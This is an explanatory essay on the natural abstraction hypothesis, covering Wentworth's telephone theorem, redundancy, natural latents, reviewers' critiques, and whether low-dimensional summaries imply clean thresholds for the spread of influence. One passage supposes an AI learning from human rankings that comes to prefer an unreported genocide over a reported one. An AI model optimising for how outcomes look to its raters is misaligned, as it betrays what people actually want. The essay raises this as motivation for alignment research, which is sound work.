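# The natural abstraction hypothesis and whether complex influence can be summarized by simple thresholds

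## What the hypothesis says and what a clean threshold requires

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that most of the detail inside a system never affects anything far from it, that human concepts pick out the few quantities that do, and that other kinds of mind, including AI systems, come to use the same ones. This would explain why people can understand a complicated world with so few concepts. For example, a litre of gas holds more molecules than anyone could track, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of what it does to its surroundings. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), set out the hypothesis in April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

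A related idea is that the spread of influence can depend on a simple threshold. An epidemic grows when each case causes more than one new case on average, and dies out when each causes fewer, so one number and one critical value summarise millions of separate encounters. Even if complicated systems do reduce to a few quantities at a distance, that does not by itself imply that the spread of a rumour, a run of bank failures or the uptake of a new technology has such a threshold.

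### Three claims about one gear

Wentworth split the hypothesis into three sub-claims. A gear turning in a gearbox, an example from his earlier post *Anatomy of a Gear*, illustrates each one.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary "much lower-dimensional than the system itself". A summary here is any quantity computed from a system's detailed state that keeps only part of its information, and a low-dimensional one takes far fewer numbers to write down. Each atom in the gear moves in three dimensions, so the velocities of n atoms take 3n numbers, and n is vast even for a speck of metal. But if someone measured every atom in one patch, nearly everything they could learn about the rest of the gearbox would come from the atoms' average motion, which gives a single number, the gear's rotation speed.

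Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people already use in everyday thought and language. For example, a mechanic who has never heard of atoms still talks about how fast the gear turns. Convergence is the claim that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn approximately the same summaries, so a neural network trained to predict the gearbox would also learn to track rotation speed.

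Any of these sub-claims could fail while the others held. Small summaries might exist that human language ignores, or people might agree only because they share a type of brain, while a machine divided the gearbox up differently. Wentworth therefore proposed a separate test for each. To test abstractability, he would run a detailed simulation of something realistic and check whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional. To test human-compatibility, he would check whether that information matches objects people recognise. To test convergence, he would train predictors in a simulated world whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then look for those abstractions inside the predictors. He added that the tools for such tests did not yet exist. More than four years later, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, still described convergence as common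 in practice but without robust mathematical guarantees, a gap they aim to close with their theorems.

The claim varies in strength. In the 2021 version, the summaries are "exactly" the concepts humans typically use, but in the Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a later set of Wentworth's slides, only "most human concepts" work this way. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he conceded that some human words may miss the natural boundaries and that others name clusters with blurred edges. For example, a whale sits near the edge of the fish cluster and also belongs with the mammals, and there need not be a clean line between the two. He also conceded that his framework, which is based on probability, handles mathematical concepts badly.

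In the same interview, he offered an everyday argument for convergence. A baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. He estimated that a learner with no prior sense of what counts as a concept would need around two to the power of a million examples to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples. This shows that babies bring strong expectations to the task, but not that those expectations come from the physics of information at a distance. The similarity of human brains would explain the result just as well.

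The summary you need also depends on the question. Rotation speed will not predict the sound the gear makes when a hammer hits it, because the sound depends on how all its small parts vibrate. No short list of numbers captures how cloth folds. A few average concentrations describe a well-stirred fluid but not oil floating on water. Wentworth claims that a small summary answers a broad class of questions about things that are not too close by.

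### The sled, and what carries over

A second example, from *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, bears more directly on thresholds. Early scientists want to know what determines the speed of a sled on a slope. For all they know, billions of things could matter, including the angle, the weight, the weather, the planets, and foxes running through the woods. They find by experiment that when they hold about a dozen variables fixed, the sled reaches the same speed every time.

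Wentworth takes this result to mean that, given those dozen variables, everything else in the universe is irrelevant to the speed. The foxes may still shake the ground a little and so alter the surface, but they can affect the speed only through those variables. The reasoning also applies when predictions are imperfect. If the scientists can predict the speed to within 1%, all the other variables together can influence only that remaining 1%.

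He acknowledges that the list can miss a variable. If every laboratory works at ordinary air pressure, nobody will notice that air pressure belongs on the list, and the predictions will fail when someone tests a sled in a vacuum. He hopes that the same dozen variables will determine the speed of other sleds on other hills, but accepts that someone may have to measure that speed for each combination.

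### Why alignment researchers wanted it to be true

A difficulty about human goals motivated Wentworth. People care about trees, cars and other people, but hardly anyone cares about particles. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he described this using latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly but that explain how the observed quantities are related. For example, a person's eyes receive light, their mind infers a tree, and their values are about the inferred tree.

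Suppose an AI system tries to learn what people want by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little news coverage. Most people will miss it in the pictures and rank that world about as high as a peaceful one. If the pictures include a news photograph of a mass grave, they will rank the world low. The system may then conclude that people prefer an unreported genocide to a reported one, because it has learned what makes a world look good to the people ranking it. Those people wanted the victims to be alive, but a system can pursue that only if its model of the world contains something that corresponds to a person and to that person's being alive.

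If convergence holds, a capable system will form such concepts anyway as it learns to predict the world, and its designers can look for them inside it. This is why Wentworth thinks the hypothesis, if true, would "dramatically simplify" alignment. It would not solve alignment completely, since a system can have an excellent concept of a person without caring about people. It also would not help with human concepts that correspond to nothing real. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

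### The tools: a room with two thermometers

The arguments for and against the hypothesis use a few terms from probability and causal reasoning, all of which can be illustrated with one toy example. A room is either warm or cold, with equal probability. It has two thermometers, A and B. Each shows the true state nine times in ten, and their errors are independent.

A **probability distribution** assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. For the room, warm and cold each have a probability of one half.

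**Entropy** measures, in bits, how uncertain a distribution leaves someone. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the outcomes. The room has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. A room that was warm nine days in ten would have only 0.47 bits, because guessing "warm" would usually be right.

Two quantities are **conditionally independent** given a third if, once the third is known, learning one doesn't help predict the other. Thermometers A and B agree 82% of the time, so a warm reading on A raises the probability of a warm reading on B well above the original 50%. But if the room is already known to be warm, the probability that B shows "warm" is 90% whatever A shows.

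**Mutual information**, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X after learning Y. A single thermometer provides 0.53 bits about the room. The two thermometers share 0.32 bits, but none once the room's state is known.

In a **Markov chain**, each step depends on the past only through the step just before it. If the room switches state with probability one tenth every hour, its state at two o'clock depends on its state at noon only through its state at one o'clock. The state at noon shares 0.53 bits of information with the state at one o'clock, 0.32 with the state at two and 0.20 with the state at three. Wentworth's telephone theorem concerns what information, if any, remains after many steps of such a chain.

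A **causal graph** draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here, arrows run from the heater to the room and from the room to each thermometer. An **intervention** sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. Holding a match under thermometer A makes it show "warm" but leaves the probability that B shows "warm" at 50%, whereas seeing A show "warm" without intervening would have raised that probability to 82%. Switching on the heater affects both thermometers. The difference between observing and intervening matters for any claim about influence, because two variables can share a lot of information even when neither affects the other.

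In these terms, a system is abstractable if its far-apart parts are nearly conditionally independent, meaning that their details share almost no mutual information given a small summary. That summary is the state of the room for the two thermometers and the rotation speed for two patches of the gear.

### What makes a threshold clean

Influence dynamics are the process by which a change in one part of a system alters other parts, which may alter further parts in turn. Infections pass between people this way, and defaults between banks. A control parameter is a quantity, such as temperature or a transmission rate, whose value decides how the system behaves. A clean threshold is a critical value that meets three requirements:

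- it involves few variables;
- the outcome changes sharply when the system crosses it;
- it carries over to other systems of the same kind, with no need to refit it each time.

This is a working definition, since "clean threshold" is not a standard term in any field. Wentworth makes no claim about thresholds in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, so the comparison below is an inference from his examples.

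His sled has its own threshold if it starts from rest. Under the textbook law of dry friction, it stays still until the tangent of the slope's angle exceeds the coefficient of static friction, a number that describes how strongly the runners and the surface grip each other. Whether the sled moves depends on only these two variables, and the change is sharp. With a coefficient of 0.3, the sled stays still at 16 degrees and slides at 17.

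Whether this threshold carries over to other sleds depends on how it is stated. The critical angle varies with friction, so a sled on waxed runners with a coefficient of 0.1 starts to slide at just under 6 degrees. But the ratio of the slope's tangent to the coefficient has a critical value of 1 for every sled, whatever its weight. That ratio is useful only to someone who can measure the coefficient independently, say by pulling the sled across level ground with a spring scale. If the only way to find the coefficient were to tilt the slope until the sled moved, "it slides when the ratio passes 1" would be true of every sled but would not help anyone predict when the next one will slide. The same need for independent measurement applies to any proposed threshold for an epidemic, a market or a technology.

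The hypothesis bears on only one of the three requirements, that the variables be few, and supports it only partly. A summary can be much smaller than the system and still be very large. For example, the genome that trees of one species share tells an observer something about every tree of that species, but it is hundreds of millions of letters long or more. The numbers that describe a system's present state can also differ from the numbers that determine what it does next. The share of a town's people who have caught an infection is a single number, but whether it rises tomorrow may depend on who meets whom.

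The hypothesis limits how many quantities matter at a distance but leaves open the shape of the relation between them, including whether it has a sharp threshold. For example, rotation speed is a very good summary of a gear's motion, but doubling the speed of one gear doubles the speed of the next, with no critical value.

The sled experiments supported a shared list of variables, but the numbers still had to be found case by case. A threshold is one of those numbers, so it may not carry over from one system to another. It may also depend on a condition that stayed constant in every system studied, as air pressure did for the sleds.

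Arguing for a clean threshold therefore requires two explanations that the hypothesis does not provide. The first is how interactions between a system's parts turn a gradual change in a control parameter into an abrupt change in the outcome. The second is why systems that differ in their details should change abruptly at the same value of that parameter.

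## Why most detail does not matter at a distance

Wentworth's argument for small summaries starts from physics, not from how minds work. Things directly affect only what is next to them, so an influence on something far away has to pass through everything in between. Noise and chaos scramble most of the detail along the way. The information that gets through is about quantities that each step either conserves, such as energy, or copies very accurately. In an example from *Public Static*, someone types 3+4 into a calculator. The exact voltages in its circuits affect things more than a few microns away only through the answer, 7, which can affect the person who reads it.

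### How noise and chaos erase detail

Noise can hide information even when a message is accurate. Suppose someone wants to know whether a coin in another room shows heads or tails, and all they hear is whether it matches a second coin that they also can't see. They have learned whether the two coins match, but as far as they know, the first coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails.

Chaos has a similar effect even without outside noise, because it makes small errors grow exponentially. In a row of billiard balls, each ball is 6 cm across and the centres are 66 cm apart. A player shoots the first ball along the row with a slight error in the angle. It hits the second ball off centre, and the second ball leaves with an error about ten times as large. An error of a millionth of a degree grows to about one degree after six collisions. The ball struck in the seventh collision misses the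 next ball in the row.

The balls' total energy, by contrast, stays constant if the table has no friction and the balls bounce perfectly, because collisions only move energy from one ball to another. Someone who knew the total to within 1% at the start still knows it to within 1% after a thousand collisions.

Chaos of this kind destroys no information in principle, since the motion is reversible. But as *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* explains, the large-scale behaviour depends on later and later decimal places of the balls' starting positions as time passes. No instrument measures those digits, so even a superintelligence would do best to track the energy and treat the rest as random.

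A calculation in the same post shows that a few unknown input bits can make an output almost unpredictable. It uses a function that turns a million input bits into one output bit, with a coin flip deciding the output for each possible input. Someone who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits is still left with about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, and almost exactly half of them give an output of 1. That person has less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output.

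A majority vote is much less sensitive to missing bits than a random function. If the output is 1 whenever more than half of the million bits are 1, the 50 missing bits matter only when the count is very close to half. For random inputs, the known bits settle the result about 96% of the time. A majority vote also has a sharp threshold, so a system with a sharp threshold can still be predictable when a great deal of detail is missing. But almost all possible functions are more like the random one, and the calculation does not show which kind describes a given physical or social system.

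### A gas and a circuit

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and each takes six numbers to describe, three for its position and three for its velocity. After the molecules have collided for a while, only three numbers from the starting state still help predict what the gas will do: its energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Pressure, temperature and volume contain the same information.

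These three numbers stay constant because the box isolates the gas. If the box leaks heat, the energy changes until the gas reaches room temperature, and the starting energy no longer matters either. Whether a quantity counts as conserved therefore depends on how long you wait.

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives another example, an electrical circuit. Engineers treat a resistor as a single component that obeys V = IR, where V is the voltage across it, I the current through it and R its resistance. They ignore the shape of its wires and the motion of its molecules. This works because, once they know this summary, the motion of molecules in one resistor provides no information about the motion of molecules in a distant component.

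Lecture slides on edX list two of the conditions for this simplification: the magnetic flux outside the components and the charge inside them must both stay constant. The voltages around any loop then add up to zero, as do the currents flowing into any junction. According to course notes from MIT, such models commonly fail because they ignore the fields around the components or the finite speed of light. At 50 Hz, an electromagnetic wave is about 6,000 km long, so every part of a 10 cm circuit board is effectively at the same point in the cycle. At 1 GHz, the wave is only about 30 cm long, so a single voltage no longer describes a wire that runs across the board.

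The circuit is weaker evidence for abstractability than the gas, because people design circuits so that a few numbers will describe them. The edX slides describe the conditions as constraints that engineers impose on themselves to simplify analysis.

### The telephone theorem

In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and errors build up along the line. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) treats the physical world as such a game. For example, a thermometer across the kitchen can respond to a hot toaster only through the layers of air in between. If the air is cooler than the toaster by a predictable amount, an observer can correct for the difference and no information is lost, but unpredictable air currents do erase information.

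The layers form a Markov chain, X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, where X₀ is the state of the toaster and each later X is the state of a layer of air that completely surrounds the one before. In the gas, each X is the state of all the molecules at one moment.

The version of the theorem below comes from *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's work by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner. It uses a summary f_t(X_t) = P(X₀ | X_t), which is the set of probabilities that someone who sees only layer t should assign to the possible original states. The theorem has two parts:

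- f_t(X_t) retains everything in layer t that helps to predict X₀;
- as t increases, f_t(X_t) converges to a limit.

The first part follows almost directly from the definition. Chan's proof of the second part has four steps:

1. Each layer depends on the original only through the layer before it, so it cannot contain more information about the original than that layer did. The mutual information I(X₀; X_t) can therefore only fall or stay the same.
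2. Mutual information is never negative. If it starts out finite, it must approach some limit, because it can't keep falling by a noticeable amount forever.
3. Far enough along the chain, I(X₀; X_t) and I(X₀; X_{t+k}) are therefore almost equal, however large k is. In a Markov chain, their difference is exactly I(X₀; X_t | X_{t+k}), the extra information that layer t would give about the original to someone who already knew layer t+k.
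4. Since layer t would add almost nothing, P(X₀ | X_t, X_{t+k}) is close to P(X₀ | X_{t+k}). But layer t+k never adds anything for someone who already knows layer t, so the same quantity also equals P(X₀ | X_t). The summaries of the two layers must therefore nearly agree.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, quantifies the last step. If two layers' information about the original differs by only 0.0001 bits, the probabilities they support differ by less than 0.6 percentage points on average.

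Suppose the message is two random bits. Each step flips the first bit with probability 0.05 and copies the second perfectly. The correlation between the first bit and its original value is 0.9^t after t steps.

| Steps | Correlation of noisy bit with original | Chance that it matches | Information left in noisy bit | Information left in copied bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 95% | 0.71 bits | 1 bit |
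| 10 | 0.35 | 67% | 0.09 bits | 1 bit |
| 20 | 0.12 | 56% | 0.01 bits | 1 bit |
| 50 | 0.005 | 50.3% | 0.00002 bits | 1 bit |

The total information falls from 2 bits towards 1, and the summary converges to just the second bit. After 50 steps, a reader is certain of the second bit's original value but has almost even odds on the first.

Wentworth concludes that, over a long enough chain, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. He calls the quantities that carry the surviving information deterministic constraints. Each has exactly the same value whether it is computed from one layer or the next. The second bit is one example, and the energy of an isolated gas is another.

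The constraint needs to be exact only in the limit. Suppose the chance of flipping the first bit starts at 0.05 and halves at every step. No step copies the bit perfectly, but the errors shrink so quickly that the correlation with its original value levels off at about 0.81, and 0.55 bits of information about that value are never lost. Wentworth calls this a loophole and expects it to matter mainly when a system makes many copies of the same information, as in the branching trees that also describe how influence spreads.

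The flip probability in this example resembles a control parameter. For a constant flip probability, the original bit survives forever if the probability is zero, but even a small probability above zero eventually erases it. A threshold at zero noise has little practical use, since hardly any physical process is perfect. The comparison to a control parameter is inferred from the arithmetic, as Wentworth does not present the theorem as a result about thresholds.

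### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not limit the size of the summary. If every step copies a million-bit file perfectly, all million bits survive, and the theorem still holds, as it does for a gas where only three numbers survive. Genomes survive in the same way, because cells copy them accurately. The summary also may not take a convenient form such as a temperature. The proof defines it as a list of probabilities, which has more than a million entries for a message of only 20 bits.

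Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, but Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that it provides none. Wentworth agreed, saying that intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice, and that this was "arguably not true in general at all". The theorem therefore does not support the claim that only a few variables matter, which is the part of the hypothesis most necessary for a clean threshold.

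That part now rests on examples and experiments. Wentworth describes low dimension as an empirical finding and says that science could not work as it does unless something like it were often true. But direct tests are scarce. Chan, Lang and Jenner quote a 2022 update in which he reported that attempts to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, "basically did not work". He said a related attempt inside an image-generating network "worked quite well", but he had not written up either experiment.

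The theorem also gives no rate at which information disappears. Suppose each step carries eleven copies of a bit, flips each copy with probability 0.05, and then resets all of them to the majority value. The majority is wrong in about six steps per million, so the correlation with the original takes about 60,000 steps to halve, compared with about seven for a single noisy bit. Both bits are lost in the infinite limit, so the theorem does not distinguish them, although the copied bit would be an excellent summary for any observer within a few thousand steps.

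Most useful summaries are like the eleven copies. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but is lost in noise by the time its effects reach another galaxy. They ask whether there are clearly separate scales, each with its own summary, or whether one level of description blends gradually into the next. Wentworth agreed that the theory had to deal with finite distances and said this was harder than he had expected.

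Surviving information can also be impossible to use. Cryptographers have functions that are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. If one step of a chain scrambles a message with such a function, and the function gives every message a different output, the mutual information stays at its maximum, although nobody downstream could work out the original in practice. Two observers could therefore have the same information in the technical sense without either being able to recognise the other's concepts. Even when the surviving quantities are easy to read, they may not be enough to predict their own future. That would require closed equations, which involve only those quantities.

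### Redundancy and the failed link to maximum entropy

The summary in the telephone theorem depends on which layers the observer chooses. Wentworth's next definition, from 2022, removed this dependence by focusing on redundant information, which many parts of a system share. The test is to discard the value of one part, draw a new one at random given the values of the other parts, and repeat this for one part after another. Information about the original state that survives many rounds is redundant.

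How much information survives redrawing depends on the number of parts. In the room with two thermometers, each is right nine times in ten, so each redraw of one from the other multiplies the correlation with the original reading by 0.64. After ten redraws the correlation is about 0.01, and almost no information about the original reading is left. With a thousand such thermometers, the other 999 would make it almost certain whether the room was warm. A redrawn reading would therefore nearly always be based on the room's original state, though the thermometer's own particular error would be lost. Similarly, redrawing a patch of a gear recovers the rotation speed but not the motion of the patch's individual atoms.

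Wentworth argued that, given the redundant information, parts of a system that are far enough apart are independent whichever layers separate them. Chan, Lang and Jenner found the argument plausible but had only a sketch of a proof. They also showed that redundancy depends on which variables are used to describe the system. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of a point or both to the right of it, so that each position gives information about the other. If the variables are instead the pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the redundancy can disappear. Wentworth replied that physics favours variables that describe separate patches of space. One of the three reviewers remained doubtful, since a centre of mass combines many particles and is still reasonable to track.

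Wentworth also hoped to show how the leftover detail is distributed once the summary is known. In a gas at a given temperature, the detail follows a maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most uncertain distribution consistent with the known average energy. He suspected most natural abstractions work this way.

Wentworth's main tool was the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem from statistics. Suppose a fixed-size summary captures everything that a set of independent measurements reveals about an unknown parameter, however many measurements there are. Under some technical conditions, the measurements must then follow an exponential-family distribution, a class that includes the maximum-entropy distribution of a gas. He generalised the theorem to systems whose parts interact directly with only a few others, allowing for a limited number of exceptions, and Lang proved a formal version. The theorem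 assumes that the summary is small, so it cannot be used to prove this.

In *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), Wentworth offered two partial arguments for the link. The first was that each step along a chain mixes probabilities, which raises the entropy of everything except the conserved quantities. He called this argument hand-wavy, though it held in the small systems he checked by computer. The second applied the generalised theorem to redundant information, but it did not explain the exceptions. It was also unclear whether redundancy and information at a distance give the same summaries when both hold only approximately. A later attempt at a full proof failed, and Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he thought the statement itself had an 80% chance of being false.

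The telephone theorem had been Wentworth's main mathematical foundation for about a year and a half when he proposed a replacement in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023). He and David Lorell then developed a framework called natural latents, which they say provides the treatment of approximation that the earlier work lacked.

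## Natural latents: when different models must share a summary

Two people can agree about everything they observe and still explain it with different concepts. In the example of the room with two thermometers, Alice's model contains a room that is warm or cold and two thermometers that are each right nine times in ten. Bob's model leaves out the room and assumes that thermometer A shows "warm" half the time and that B matches A 82% of the time. Both models give every pair of readings the same probability, so no experiment with the thermometers could decide between them. But Bob's variable, the reading on A, does not determine Alice's variable, the state of the room, because someone who knows the reading still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the room is warm or cold.

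Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that rule this out. They ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent variables determine hers, even though she doesn't know which ones he uses.

### Mediation and redundancy

Their set-up has two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, usually separated in space or time. Alice and Bob agree on where to draw the line between the parts, and they give the same probability to every combination of values. They may disagree about everything else. Each has a latent variable, Λ, that must account for the whole relationship between the two parts. This condition is mediation:

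P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Equivalently, I(X₁;X₂ | Λ) = 0, so the parts share no information beyond what Λ explains. Redundancy is the further condition that either part alone fixes the value of Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. In practice, both usually hold only approximately, with small errors of ε_med bits for mediation and ε_red bits for redundancy. For example, temperature is an approximate natural latent for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. You can estimate the temperature from either chunk, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in the other.

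The room's state mediates between the two thermometers, but it isn't redundant, because one reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If there are eleven such thermometers on each of two walls, and each part is all the readings on one wall, then one part leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty, so the room's state is very nearly a natural latent.

### Why Bob's latent must determine Alice's

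The main theorem concerns any two latent variables. If Λ mediates between the parts, and another variable R is redundant across them, then Λ determines R. The intuition is that both parts carry R, and whatever the parts have in common has to go through Λ. The approximate version is:

H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* replaces the diagrams with a few lines of algebra on entropies. An argument of that kind has three steps:

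1. Someone who knows Λ may still be uncertain about R. Seeing X₁ as well would leave them with at most ε_red bits of that uncertainty, because X₁ nearly determines R.
2. It remains to limit what X₁ would tell them about R. Since X₂ also nearly determines R, anything X₁ reveals about R it also reveals about X₂, apart from at most another ε_red bits.
3. But to someone who knows Λ, X₁ reveals at most ε_med bits about X₂. Adding the three amounts gives the bound.

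If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent, which is a mediator, determines it. This holds for any mediator Bob could have chosen.

Conversely, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, as he did with thermometer A, because X₁ trivially accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's guarantee must cover that choice, so X₁ has to determine her latent. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ has to determine her latent too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

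The result implies that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains its information. It is also the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents for the same parts must therefore carry the same information, although they can express it differently, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Bob's latent can still contain much that Alice's lacks. He might track both the room's state and the colour of its walls. The theorem would only guarantee that his latent contains her concept, and she would still have to find it there. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

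The theorem also doesn't show that minds will form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer intuitions for why they might, but say this wasn't the paper's main focus. A system that has to make its predictions through a narrow channel should favour the smallest mediator, and a system that can't rely on any single input should favour redundant variables. Whether real minds and networks do so is an empirical question.

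### Carol's two batches

In the paper's numerical example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is zero. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same median. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias then has an average of at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

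The 0.058 average comes from biases within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of the possibilities. For these biases, the median is close to a fair coin toss. For almost all others, it is practically certain.

The bound is loose. Carol computed the median from the first batch, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero. Tracking the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

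The median is redundant but far from natural, because it leaves out most of what the batches share. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second probably has about 900 too, and knowing only that most flips were heads doesn't explain this. The table compares summaries that Carol could compute from her first batch. Only the median's redundancy error comes from the paper; the other figures follow from the same assumptions.

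| Summary of the first batch | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| None at all | 0 bits | 3.9 bits |
| Median | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Share of heads, in ten equal bands | 0.44 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Exact number of heads | 6.1 bits | 0 bits |

A finer summary explains more of what the batches share but is harder to recover from the other batch. Wentworth and Lorell treat this kind of bias as an approximate natural latent, and the ten bands account for most of the 3.9 shared bits. But no row has two small errors, even with 1,000 flips in each batch.

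### When a natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. Wentworth and Lorell call this a deterministic constraint. Suppose a clerk tears a ticket into two halves that carry the same number, and each half later picks up its own stains. The number is an exact natural latent because it can be read from either half and the stains are unrelated.

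Most systems have no exact natural latent. For example, the readings on thermometers A and B are correlated, and a latent would have to explain that correlation. But any reading on A can occur with any reading on B, so nothing about one follows with certainty from the other.

An approximate natural latent always exists if the errors can be large. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) points out that a constant, or a copy of either part, can serve as one for every pair of observables. For the two thermometers, a constant has a mediation error of 0.32 bits, which is all the information they share, so it explains nothing. A copy of A has a redundancy error of 0.68 bits. The errors are only informative when compared with the amount of information the parts share.

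Allowing approximation fixes one weakness of the telephone theorem, which describes only what survives after infinitely many steps. Wentworth and Lorell consider chains in which some component of the state almost certainly stays the same for T steps while the rest gets scrambled. That component is an approximate natural latent between the first state and the state T steps later. For instance, the bit stored as eleven noisy copies eventually disappears, but its redundancy error after 1,000 steps is only about 0.05 bits.

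Nate Soares had complained about this reliance on infinity. He had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he reviewed Wentworth's technical work shortly after Chan, Lang and Jenner did. He focused on the theorem about redundant information, found that it needed infinitely many variables, and built an example in which the infinite case was not the limit of the finite ones. He wanted a theory of ordinary concepts such as windows, of which there are only finitely many. He thought Wentworth had good intuitions but read more into his theorems than they supported.

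The natural latents framework resolves that complaint, since its bounds apply to two finite parts, but it doesn't resolve another. Soares distinguished two things that can each be small: the information that distant parts share, and the summary an observer needs to keep from each observation to learn that information. Wentworth admitted that he had been confusing them and that this left a "great big gap" in the theorems. Soares wanted to know why small summaries are so common and under what conditions they exist. Wentworth and Lorell describe what follows if a natural latent exists and give an existence condition that can be tested on a given distribution, but that condition doesn't explain why so many real-world distributions should meet it.

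### Choosing the parts

Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Chan, Lang and Jenner showed with a pair of particles that a different choice of variables can make redundancy disappear. Wentworth replied that locality makes patches of space the natural parts. Alice can describe the inside of a patch, such as a chunk of gas, in any units or coordinates, and every entropy in the theorem stays the same as long as she loses no information. The problem arises only when a description mixes distant patches.

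Jenner doubted that this distinction could be maintained. Someone could mix each patch a little with its neighbours, then repeat the step with overlapping neighbourhoods. Each step is local, but together they mix the whole system.

Locality helps less with a concept such as "dog", where the relevant parts are groups of dogs rather than patches of space. A single dog may have only three legs, so Wentworth takes random groups of a thousand or more dogs and asks what anyone could learn from each group. The general properties of dogs, including the typical genome, are then an approximate natural latent between groups. But choosing the groups seems to require already knowing what a dog is. Soares raised the same worry about defining a window by what other windows have in common.

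Wentworth compares this to clustering, where an algorithm alternates between assigning each animal to the cluster it fits best and recalculating each cluster's typical features from its members. Membership and typical features depend on each other, as in simultaneous equations, but usually only a few solutions satisfy both definitions. He argues that the exact choice of features shouldn't matter much, because dogs form a cluster whether the researcher looks at genomes, faces or barks. This is plausible for animals, whose features have a common origin in their genes. It is less clear for things like jobs or political movements, where different features may well suggest different groups.

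The choice of parts also matters for thresholds, which Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss. A clean threshold needs a control parameter that people can measure before the change happens, and redundancy provides one. If the friction on a slope is the same everywhere, someone can measure it on the top metre and predict whether a sled will slide on the next. The parts here are patches of one slope. The threshold applies to other slopes only if something is also redundant across slopes, and that needs separate evidence.

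### Information that no single part holds

Redundancy fails for properties of a whole that don't show up in any of its parts. A single atom in a dog doesn't show that it belongs to a dog, since the same atom in the same state could be in a cat. A fragment of DNA would show this, but not every system has such a fragment. In a tiny machine, the position of one arm might be consistent with two different tasks, and only the arrangement of all the arms would show which one the machine was doing.

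The weaker version of the redundancy condition is instead too permissive, since it only requires that an observer can recover the latent with any one part missing. A dog easily meets this requirement, but an observer could still recognize the dog with half its atoms missing, so the condition captures little of what makes "dog" such a robust concept.

Wentworth has suggested something in between, such as being able to recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms, but he hasn't found a version that works. Some codes reveal a message from any 2% of their pieces and nothing from any smaller sample. These would satisfy the condition without behaving like an ordinary concept. Each piece of such a code has to hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting how much each piece can hold might exclude these codes, but he describes the problem as open.

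Another proposal is to use moments as the parts instead of atoms. Every frame of a video of a dog shows a dog, so "dog" is redundant across frames. A third is to build concepts in layers, with molecules defined over atoms and larger structures defined over molecules. Neither has yet led to a theorem comparable to the one for two parts.

This gap could matter for the spread of influence. Whether a network of contacts is connected, for example, depends on the whole network, so one person's list of friends isn't enough to determine it. If a threshold depends on such a fact, natural latents in their present form won't identify it.

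### Many parts and heavy tails

The proven bounds get worse as the number of parts grows beyond two. Wentworth and Lorell's example is 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. Any 999 of the rolls give about the same estimate of the bias, but treating every roll as a separate part gives a very poor bound. They recommend grouping the rolls into two batches of 500.

Grouping works only when there are enough observations. Three flips of a biased coin, for example, can't be divided into batches that each reveal the bias. The errors shrink gradually between 3 flips and 1,000, with no sharp cutoff.

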